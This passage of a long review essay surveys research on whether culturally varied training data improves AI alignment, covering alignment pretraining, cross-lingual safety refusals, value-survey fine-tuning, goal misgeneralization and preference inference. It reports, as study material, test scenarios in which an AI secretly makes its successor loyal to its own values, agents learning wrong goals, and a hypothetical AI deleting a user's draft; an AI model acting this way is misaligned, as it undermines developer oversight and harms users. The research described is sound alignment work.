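The best evidence that pretraining text shapes behaviour comes from an experiment on text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of English. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text filtered to remove most documents that discussed AI or portrayed evil machines. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

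Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. "Familiar" scenarios are those that the synthetic documents covered, and the last column is for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

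| Text about AI in pretraining | Familiar scenarios (%) | New scenarios (%) | Familiar, after post-training (%) | Familiar, after post-training, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% show little tendency either way. The 9% score shows a strong tendency, and only 1% of the text produced it. After all four models went through the same post-training, 60% to 70% of the gap between the first and last models remained.

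More surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had learned from the documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the model that had learned only from ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. This result is hard to reconcile with any simple version of premise 7, in which a model adopts whatever values its training text displays. It also means that a tradition's stories of cruelty or revenge need not make a model crueller.

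The form of the text also mattered. Tice and colleagues tried teaching good behaviour through fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the plainer documents, perhaps because stories are largely plot and scenery, or because the plainer documents were more like the test. This counts against Varshney's hope that models could learn duties from epics, though a larger model might learn more from a story than these did.

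Results on when to add text are more hopeful for languages that have little of it. When Tice and colleagues added about half a billion tokens of the good documents at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 15% of the time after post-training. Spreading ten times as many tokens across all of pretraining lowered this only slightly further, to 13%. Jacaranda Health's 322 million tokens of Swahili are similar in scale to the half billion. If text about a community's values worked in the same way, a modest collection could have a large effect.

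The experiment can't show whether training on more languages and cultures would change a model's values, because all four models learned from English and none learned from a wider range of cultures than the others. The synthetic documents also described directly how an AI behaves, which a Samoan folk tale doesn't do, and there were about 2,800 of them for each familiar scenario. Even these documents had a narrow effect, since the models' scores on a test of broad personality traits hardly changed.

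A direct test of claim B would keep this design but vary the cultures in the training text instead. One model could train on text by people in a few countries, and another on the same number of tokens by people in a hundred countries. Both would get the same post-training. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each model at about $35,000, so the main obstacle is probably collecting the text.

### How much culture post-training contains

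Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and developers choose that text for different reasons. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets. A sample counted as cultural if it involved things like local knowledge, social norms, values, stereotypes, food or holidays.

| Dataset | Use in training | Languages | Cultural samples (%) |
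|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 80 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Examples of following instructions | 114 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference ratings | 64 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning tasks | 32 | 0.8 |
| Aya | Examples of following instructions | 109 | 68.0 |
| PRISM | Preference ratings | 11 | 50.3 |

In Sahu and colleagues' figures, the preference data have a higher cultural share than the instruction data, so the decline they describe from pretraining through instructions and preferences to reasoning is not entirely consistent. The difference probably comes from mathematics, which makes up 42% of the instruction samples but only 4% of the preference samples. Within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls at every step, from 88% in pretraining to 49% in instructions, 36% in preferences and 26% in reasoning.

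The measured drop from 65% to 12% is probably larger than the real one. The labelling model saw whole pretraining documents but only the user's side of the post-training data, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a local dish. Sahu and colleagues also took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so English made up about 12% of their pretraining sample, far below its share of the text models usually learn from.

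The labels are uncertain. Three people labelled some of the samples by hand, and Sahu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The people's agreement with one another on whether and how a sample was cultural ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean. The labelling model's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Such low agreement makes small differences in the table meaningless, but it can hardly explain why reasoning data contain almost no cultural content.

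Sahu and colleagues started with the English part of each dataset and added the other languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The cultural samples covered more and more places, but the share of samples that were cultural soon levelled off. Translation is one reason, since translating a million algebra problems into Hindi adds a million Hindi samples but no information about India.

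Who writes the data seems to matter more than how many languages it covers. Dolci has slightly more languages than Aya, but the share of cultural samples is more than five times as high in Aya. Aya's samples came from an international community whose members wrote prompts in their own languages. PRISM also came from an international group, and half its samples are cultural even though it covers only eleven languages. Claim B is therefore more plausible for text written by people in many cultures than for text that is merely in many languages.

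Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their labels could improve a model. They attached labels for culture, place, subject and task to the training examples, hiding many of them at random so that the model wouldn't depend on them. They trained two copies of a small model on the same examples, one with the labels and one without. The labels raised accuracy by 8 points on a test of social norms in different countries, 6 points on a test of stereotyping and 2.3 points on a test of general knowledge. They didn't change accuracy on mathematics, and they lowered it by 1 point on a test of everyday local knowledge.

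Both copies had the same examples, so these gains did not come from more diverse data. In a separate experiment, Sahu and colleagues took a post-trained model and trained it further on only the cultural examples. Its score on social norms rose by 0.2 points, and its score on mathematics fell by 5.

None of this shows that post-training erases what a model learned earlier, and Sahu and colleagues say the extent of any such loss is unknown. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in the moral answers of OLMo 2, an open model, to the model's training data. Most of the matches came from pretraining, but answers in other languages matched data from later stages more than English answers did. The stages with the least cultural content could therefore influence a model's moral answers in Bengali more than those in English. But matching wording doesn't establish where an idea came from. Post-training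 data contain many step-by-step explanations, which resemble moral reasoning regardless of where the model learned its values.

### Does better language skill bring closer values?

If learning a language meant absorbing its speakers' values, models better at Danish should answer more like Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They used three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o.

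The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic, such as abortion, and to write down the replies. They did not ask for the model's own opinions, since models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The prompt never named a country, so the language was the only hint about who the imagined people were. Another model then marked each reply as for or against.

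If 60% of a model's imagined Danish respondents favour a policy and 80% of real Danes do, the model's score for that topic is 0.6 and Denmark's is 0.8. Rystrøm and colleagues took the real figures from large international surveys of values and computed a rank correlation between the two sets of scores across all the topics. Because only the order of the topics counts, a model that understated support for everything by 20 points could still get a perfect correlation of 1.

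For the Gemma models, better performance in a language was associated with closer cultural alignment in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. Each trend is based on only three models, so one unusual result could change it.

Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its cultural alignment better than its language skill did. When they asked about each topic in different wordings, the models' answers shifted far more than resampled answers from real people. A model whose answers change with the wording can't match any population closely, so part of what looks like better cultural alignment may be greater consistency. Even the best models' answers had a correlation of only about 0.4 with a country's. Most of the countries in the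 study correlated with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a country's answers were generally closer to another country's than to a model's.

The models also leaned towards American values in some languages. In Dutch, five of the six models matched people in the United States better than people in Dutch-speaking countries. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese. Two of the three that did so in Danish were older or smaller models, and the lean weakened in later ones. But the study does not establish that better models generally lose this lean.

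*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared multilingual models with monolingual ones and found no convincing evidence that the multilingual models captured moral differences between cultures any better. In general, the models rated most topics as more acceptable than survey respondents did, and treated them as matters on which cultures agree.

These results weaken claim B without refuting it. Rystrøm and colleagues compared finished models that differed in size, design and post-training, so their comparison can't show how more Danish text would have changed any one model. Danish, Dutch and Portuguese are also fairly well-resourced languages, and more text might matter most in languages where a model has very little to start with.

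### What a model loses when its languages merge

Developers usually want a model to share what it learns between languages. If it learns from English text what percentage of the human body is water, it should also be able to answer a question about this in Korean. Developers can encourage this by making the model represent a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way. Researchers call this cross-lingual alignment, which is a separate matter from whether an AI has the right goals.

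Inside a model, each layer turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Let *h* be the list for a sentence, *t* the list for its translation, and cos a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. One merging method trains the model to reduce

−log [ e^cos(*h*, *t*) / Σ e^cos(*h*, *b*) ]

where the sum runs over all the sentences *b* in the current batch. The value falls when a sentence's representation moves closer to its translation and further from unrelated sentences. Over many batches, the languages converge.

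Giving the same answer in every language is a mistake when the right answer depends on where the user lives. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of asking for the emergency number. A model that has merged its languages too thoroughly may answer 911 to everyone. Han and colleagues applied four methods of merging languages to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in six languages. One set of test questions had the same answers everywhere. The other set was about everyday life in particular places, with the place names removed.

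All four methods improved the universal answers, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points on average, and made the local answers worse. The largest local loss was 3.4 points, from a method that gained 1.9 points on the universal questions. Of the three methods that retrained the model, the one that lost the least local knowledge used 6,000 English exchanges translated into the other languages, and it gained 0.9 points on the universal questions. Translating English examples is a common way to add languages to post-training, so this is a small but direct case in which more languages made a model worse at questions whose answers vary by place.

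Han and colleagues recovered some of the lost knowledge. They compared the model's internal numbers for questions with and without a place name, then added the average difference while the model was answering. For the model trained on translated exchanges, this raised the local score from 46.9% to 48.1%. Local answers improved most when the researchers changed the model's deeper layers, and universal answers improved most when they changed layers nearer the middle. Changing both sets of layers improved both kinds of answer. But the method recovered less in models that had merged their languages more thoroughly, and Han and colleagues conclude that some of the loss is permanent.

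Using language to infer a user's culture also has problems. The test counted Spain's answers as correct for Spanish, so a model that gave Mexico's answers would have lost marks. The questions were also about facts of daily life. A model could confuse two countries' breakfasts and still represent their moral views correctly, though it would be surprising if merging affected only one of these.

### Does safe behaviour carry over between languages?

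Merging is useful where a model should give the same answer in every language. Refusals to help with serious crimes should mostly be the same across languages, but developers have taught them mainly in English. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), safety learned this way does not transfer reliably to other languages, especially those with less data.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) measured how much refusal training transfers between languages. They took two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, that no longer reliably refused harmful requests and taught them to refuse again, using examples in different sets of languages. They then tested the models in twelve European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer. The larger languages are English, German,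 French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Languages in the refusal training | 8B model, larger languages | 8B model, smaller languages | 70B model, larger languages | 70B model, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| The six larger languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
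| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Most of the effect of English-only training carried over to the smaller languages. In the larger model, it cut the share of harmful answers in those languages from 69% to 9%. Training in all twelve languages cut it to under 1%, with the greatest difference in Slovenian, where almost 20% of answers were still harmful after English-only training. The smaller model, however, did better in the smaller languages after English-only training than after training in all twelve, so Krasnodębska and colleagues' conclusion that English alone is not enough holds only for the larger model.

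Each added language also made the training set larger by 2,889 examples. Quantity probably doesn't fully explain the larger model's results, because even with six times as many examples, all in the larger languages, 5.2% of its answers in the smaller languages were harmful. Transfer was also more similar between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. All twelve languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so transfer from English to Amharic or Khmer could be much worse.

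In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other official bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested two open models in ten languages. The languages included Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and people checked the models' answers. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. This was true of Japanese and Mandarin as well as languages with less data.

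The testers had few reviewers for most languages and based their results on a single run. They also found that literal translations made poor tests. Some models refused indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi because a blunt refusal would seem rude. A checker who expects an English-style "no" could misjudge such an answer.

The pattern is less clear for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In results published by the UK AI Security Institute, safeguards were marginally stronger in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%. In some cases the languages did not differ noticeably, and in others English did worse. The gap between languages isn't these agents' main safety problem, because they failed more than half the tests even in English, their best-supported language.

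Two studies looked inside models to see why transfer between languages is incomplete. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' representations of harmful requests in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to those in English. The study reports a correlation and does not claim to show a cause. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified a small set of internal pathways that carry safe behaviour from well-resourced languages to others. Adjusting only those pathways improved safety in the other languages and left general abilities largely intact. Both findings are consistent with a real but limited connection between languages.

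This research supports adding languages to safety training, but supports claim B only in a limited sense. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same fourteen categories of crime in every language, so their models learned one standard more reliably and did not learn a new one from Latvia or Slovenia. Making a model behave equally well for everyone is valuable, and may be the clearest way extra languages help alignment. But the method works because people broadly agree on the answers. Where they disagree, it would teach everyone's model the answer the developer picked.

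### Training a model on what people say they value

A developer who wants a model to have broader values could train it directly on people's answers to surveys about values. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this with six models of between 4 and 9 billion parameters. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. They trained each model on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, China and Serbia. Then they asked the models to answer as other respondents, based on details such as country, age, sex and education.

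Zhang and colleagues measured two things. The first was cultural alignment, the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's:

*A* = E[ *S*(*M*(*q* | *p*, *c*), *H*(*q* | *p*, *c*)) ]

Here *M* is the model's answer to question *q* as person *p* from country *c*, *H* is the real answer, and E is the average over questions, countries and people. Diversity is the average difference between the model's own answers when it plays two people *i* and *j* from different countries:

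*D* = E[ 1 − *S*(*M*(*q* | *pᵢ*, *cᵢ*), *M*(*q* | *pⱼ*, *cⱼ*)) ]

If a question's options have no natural order, the similarity *S* is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If *k* options run in order, such as from full trust to none, answers *y* and *z* have a similarity of 1 − |*y* − *z*|/(*k* − 1). With four options, neighbouring answers score 0.67 and opposite extremes score 0. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the results by 100.

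Training raised every model's alignment score by 1.7 to 11.9 points. It also made the answers far more uniform. The table shows each model's diversity before and after training on all 14 countries, and how many different answers it gave per question.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Different answers before | Different answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
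| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.6 | |

After training, several models gave the same answer to a given question for nearly every person they played, whether Nigerian or New Zealander. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data made little difference, and diversity still fell below 11 in every model. So the uniformity was not simply due to American or Australian answers outweighing the others.

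If a model can't predict who holds the minority view, it gets a higher alignment score by always giving the majority answer than by reproducing the real range of opinion. Suppose that 60% of people in every country answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them and has a diversity of zero. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of the people it simulates has the same diversity as the real population, 48, but matches only 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

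Some of the models' answers were worse than this explanation predicts. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models favored this answer because it was close to most people's. But always choosing "trust somewhat" would have earned a higher score, because it matched most people's answer exactly.

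This training can hurt minorities most. Alignment for one Nigerian persona fell in every model family after training, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6, while the average across everyone rose.

The diversity figure of 37.9 for real people includes differences between individuals within a culture as well as differences between cultures. A model that answered at random would also have high diversity, but no cultural understanding, and some of the variety before training may have been this kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues say that more diversity is not always better.

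The study also tested only one kind of training, in which a model imitates example answers. Training on preference ratings could work differently, though it has its own problems when people want opposite things. All the prompts were in English, and the models were small. The tests were questionnaires, and a model's survey answers may not predict what it would do for a user. Still, the study shows that one common way of adding cultural data can raise the usual score while erasing much of the disagreement in the data.

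Less wasteful methods may exist. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a single Llama model to answer value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Five people had answered each Indonesian question, and they often disagreed. The model was 65.1% accurate when trained on only the majority's answer and 68.9% accurate when trained on all five people's answers. So the minority answers helped even when the model had to predict a single correct answer. The test didn't measure whether the model could also reproduce the disagreement.

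Their work includes one of the few direct comparisons between training on one culture's values and training on several. A version with a separate set of adjustments for Sri Lanka scored 83.4% on the Sri Lankan questions, while a version that shared one set across China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka scored 87.3%. The Chinese and Indonesian data seem to have helped the model judge Sri Lankan values, as claim B predicts. But the training data included only 203 Sri Lankan questions, and the additional data may mainly have taught the model how to handle the question format. Replacing the Chinese and Indonesian value questions with the same number of geography questions would help show which explanation is right.

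## Why varied data do not settle what an AI should value

Even if better experiments supported claim B, and data from more cultures reliably brought a model's answers closer to people's, the developer would still have to work out what those answers imply for the model's conduct. One of the two main objections to the diversity argument is that data can't settle this, however varied they are. The same evidence can fit several incompatible conclusions about what people value, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Varied data can still rule out some wrong conclusions.

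### A coin that was always in the same place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end had earned the same points as going for the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

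Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

The original levels were already varied in other ways. A computer generated a different layout for each one, and a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 of them. This variety helped the agent survive but gave it no information about its goal, because the coin never moved. In the follow-up, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

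Some wrong guesses take more variety to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese around a small area near that corner, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had never separated colour from shape, so it would have produced the same agent whether the developer wanted lines or yellow things.

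### What one culture's text can leave open

Text from a single culture may contain coincidences like these. Suppose that in all the stories a model learns from, good sons and daughters help their ageing parents stay in their own homes, which is also what the parents want. These stories would not show the model whether being a good son or daughter means protecting parents' independence or doing what they wish. Stories from a place where most old people want to live with their children, and good children take them in, would rule out the guess about independence. If the parallel with the game holds, fairly few such stories might be enough.

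They would have to be the right kind of stories, though. A million more stories from the first culture, or the same stories translated into Hindi, would help no more than extra levels with the coin at the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes using a second program to keep looking for training levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible score. This made agents less likely to learn the wrong goal. A developer could similarly look for communities where a model's guess about a value fails, and might find one in the next town sooner than on another continent.

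The parallel is weakest in how success is scored. In the game, the agent always earned points for reaching the coin, wherever it was, but text has no such points. A story may praise the daughter who takes her father in, but the narrator probably shares the local values.

The follow-up to the coin experiment included an agent that, after its ordinary training, practised on levels from the new setting. It received no points on those levels, yet it learned to go back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. The points from its ordinary training fitted both goals, so its pursuit of the coin must have come partly from its learning algorithm, which the researchers had designed for such cases.

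### The same person in many situations

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to work out goals from behaviour, face a similar problem and have a mathematical result about how variety helps. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent, such as a mouse, that takes the shortest path through a maze to square *x* and passes through square *y* on the way. Perhaps only *x* attracts the mouse, or perhaps *y* does too, but less.

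An observer who can move the walls can find out. If the mouse goes to *y* when *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4, *y* must also attract it. If the mouse values a reward 20% less for each step it has to wait, *y* must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what *x* is worth.

Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can arrange any situation needs surprisingly few of them. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of outcomes. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best outcome, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. Then, for every other outcome *s*, the agent chooses between having *s* for certain and a gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability *α* and the best one otherwise. At the value of *α* where the agent switches from one to the other,

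*R*(*s*) = *αR*(worst) + (1 − *α*)*R*(best)

where *R* is the score the agent gives an outcome. With 1,000 outcomes, about ten rounds find the best and ten more find the worst. Seven further rounds, each halving the possible range of *α*, place all the others to within 1% of the distance between worst and best. Only the units remain unknown, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

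A single situation reveals far less. In Amin and Singh's simulated mazes, where the top reward was 10, the best method that used only one maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average.

This is probably the best mathematical support for claim B, since it shows that varied observations can identify a goal almost completely. But those observations are of a single agent in varied circumstances, while text from a hundred cultures mostly describes a hundred groups, each in its own circumstances. If families in one country take their parents in and families in another use care homes, they may want different things, or they may only have different incomes and sizes of flat. Following the same families after a care home opens nearby, or after they emigrate, might reveal more about their values than text from another hundred countries.

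### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Amin and Singh also assume that the agent always acts in the best way for its goals. People don't. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption and describes a person as a goal, *R*, which scores outcomes, and a planner, *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour, *π*, is *p*(*R*). An observer sees only *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*, which is like working out two numbers from their product.

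For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each goal as *p* would treat its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

A person who always chooses the best option by the standard *R* behaves exactly like a person who always chooses the worst option by the standard −*R*. Someone who would do the same things out of habit, whatever the goal, also behaves this way and may value nothing.

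The same is true of whole communities. Suppose a widow can no longer live alone, and families in three communities respond differently. The table gives scores for taking her in, paying a carer and moving her into a care home, in that order.

| Community | What families do | Scores if they choose the best option | Scores if they choose the worst option | Scores if they follow habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
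| A | Take her in | 3, 2, 1 | −3, −2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | Pay a carer | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −3, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | Use a care home | 2, 1, 3 | −2, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |

All three explanations predict every family's behaviour perfectly, but they would lead an AI to help in different ways. An AI that believed families choose the best option would help those in community A prepare a room for the widow. If it believed they choose the worst option, it would try to keep her out of the house.

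Adding communities doesn't solve the problem. The table allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations if each community may have its own kind of planner, and three if all humans plan in the same way. Ten more communities would raise the first number to about 1.6 million and leave the second at three. Observing each community more wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can perfectly predict what the person will do in every situation.

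Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. By this measure, the theory that people pursue the opposite of their apparent goals is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it takes very little code to add two minus signs. (One could invent a programming language in which this was false, but it would be a contrived one.)

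The habit theory is probably simpler than the true theory, since it only has to list what people do, whereas a realistic theory also has to describe their errors in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include that difference and thousands like it.

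An AI that can't choose between these theories also can't find a course of action that is safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, it falls short of the best course of action by at least half the largest possible shortfall when measured by some goal consistent with the person's behaviour.

### Mistakes that look like values

A sensible developer would assume that people pursue their goals reasonably well. This rules out the most absurd explanations of their behavior, such as that families look for the worst place to put a widow, but it leaves many plausible ones that differ on which actions are mistakes.

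*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The student probably underestimated the work. But an AI with the wrong theory of human error might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

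Communities present the same difficulty. Suppose that families in some region borrow two years' income to pay for a wedding. They may value weddings that highly, or they may overestimate how harshly the neighbours would judge a smaller one. If the first explanation is right, an AI should help them find a loan; if the second is, it should talk to them about a cheaper wedding. If the AI finds the same custom in thirty more regions, it will learn that the custom is common, but both explanations will still fit.

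Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data instead of relying on a developer's assumptions. The system observed a person doing many tasks, and they assumed that the person planned the same way in each. They point out that the person's behavior still fits the opposite goal under this assumption, so they needed a second assumption, which was either that the person planned almost optimally or that the system already knew the person's goal for some of the tasks.

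The results, from simulated people in small grid worlds, were mixed. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but this gain was far smaller than the accuracy lost by using a neural network that planned less precisely than an exact method. A modern network might plan much better, but it would still need the added assumption. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way in different tasks, and assuming this of people in different societies is presumably stronger still.

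However, an observer with a good theory of error can learn from people's mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so an observer could not tell which one the person prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference to an observer who knows about the optimism.

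Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. They expect that a few assumptions plus enough data could solve the problem. On this view, data from more cultures can be very useful once a developer has chosen the assumptions, but they can't replace that choice.

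### What people say about their reasons

An obvious reply is that a language model learns from people's diaries, apologies and advice columns as well as from descriptions of their behavior. The student may write "I should have started earlier", and the bride's father may write that he wanted a small wedding but feared the gossip. Many such statements together give the model direct evidence about which actions people regard as mistakes.

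Technically, the theorem also covers what people write. Writing is a kind of behaviour, and someone who always acted against their own goals would presumably misdescribe them. Believing what people write is a normative assumption, but a very reasonable one. If we accept it, we can use text to rule out many theories that observing people's other behaviour would leave open. The reply therefore resolves the more extreme versions of the problem.

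Varied data help less when people's accounts of their own values are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these accounts can change with the order of the questions. They also describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the data include a person's answers from before and after the argument, the developer has to decide which one expresses the person's real judgement.

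*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the inferences that models and people draw from another person's choices, and found that they matched closely. Models therefore seem to have learned from text much of how people ordinarily infer one another's motives, as the reply requires. But the models also predicted that people would act more rationally than they really do, a mistake that humans tend to make about one another too.

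This error matters because an observer who overrates people's rationality will mistake their errors for values. Such an observer would conclude from the ruinous wedding that the family wanted it more than anything else the money could buy. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. Still, a model that learns from human interpretations of behaviour will tend to learn the faults in those interpretations too.

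Data from more cultures may not correct those faults, because the missing assumption itself varies between cultures. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. She attributed this to different conceptions of what a person is, rather than to differences in what the two groups knew. A model trained on enough text from both countries could predict how readers in Chicago and Chennai would each explain the wedding. It would then have two good theories of why the family borrowed the money, and more text of the same kind would not show which was right.

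Even so, learning two theories is better than learning one and treating it as fact. A model that has learned both could ask the family, which is a real benefit of varied text, though it depends on the developer having trained the model to ask.

### From what people value to what an AI should do

Even if a model overcame all these difficulties and had an exact account of what everyone values, that account would not determine what the model should do. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further assumption.

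Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as a case of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's goal as the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what a person values is a fact about that person, even if it is hard to establish. Hume's point applies more directly to the step from what people value to how an AI should act.

A model trained in 1800 on everything anyone had ever written would have learned that many societies accepted slavery, and that some people, including many who were enslaved, condemned it. Text from more languages, and especially from enslaved people, would have given it a much fairer picture of the disagreement, but that picture would still only have described what people thought. The developer would have needed a moral premise, such as that nobody may own another person, to conclude that an AI must not help a slave trader. The text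 might well have included that premise, along with others that contradicted it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that developers shouldn't try to close this gap by finding the true moral theory. People hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so even a developer who had found a convincing theory would be imposing it on others. The paper instead proposes choosing principles for AI in a way that respects this disagreement. That aim seems sensible, but it also rests on a moral premise that the data can't establish, which is that one should not impose contested values on people.

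The AI could also ask people what to do each time. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this wouldn't scale to large numbers of decisions, and that each answer would raise Hume's problem again because it is only another fact about what somebody thinks. The second objection is logically correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. A patient's answer to a doctor is also only a fact about what the patient thinks, and doctors act on it because they accept that patients may decide about their own bodies.

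For many tasks, a developer needs only a modest premise of this kind. Shah replied to Tan that the main aim is an AI that does a particular job as its user intended. If so, the premise is roughly that users may decide such things for themselves. Few people would dispute this for booking a flight, but it is much more open to dispute when the job affects people who didn't ask for it. Somebody has to decide that those people's values should count before they can.

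### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

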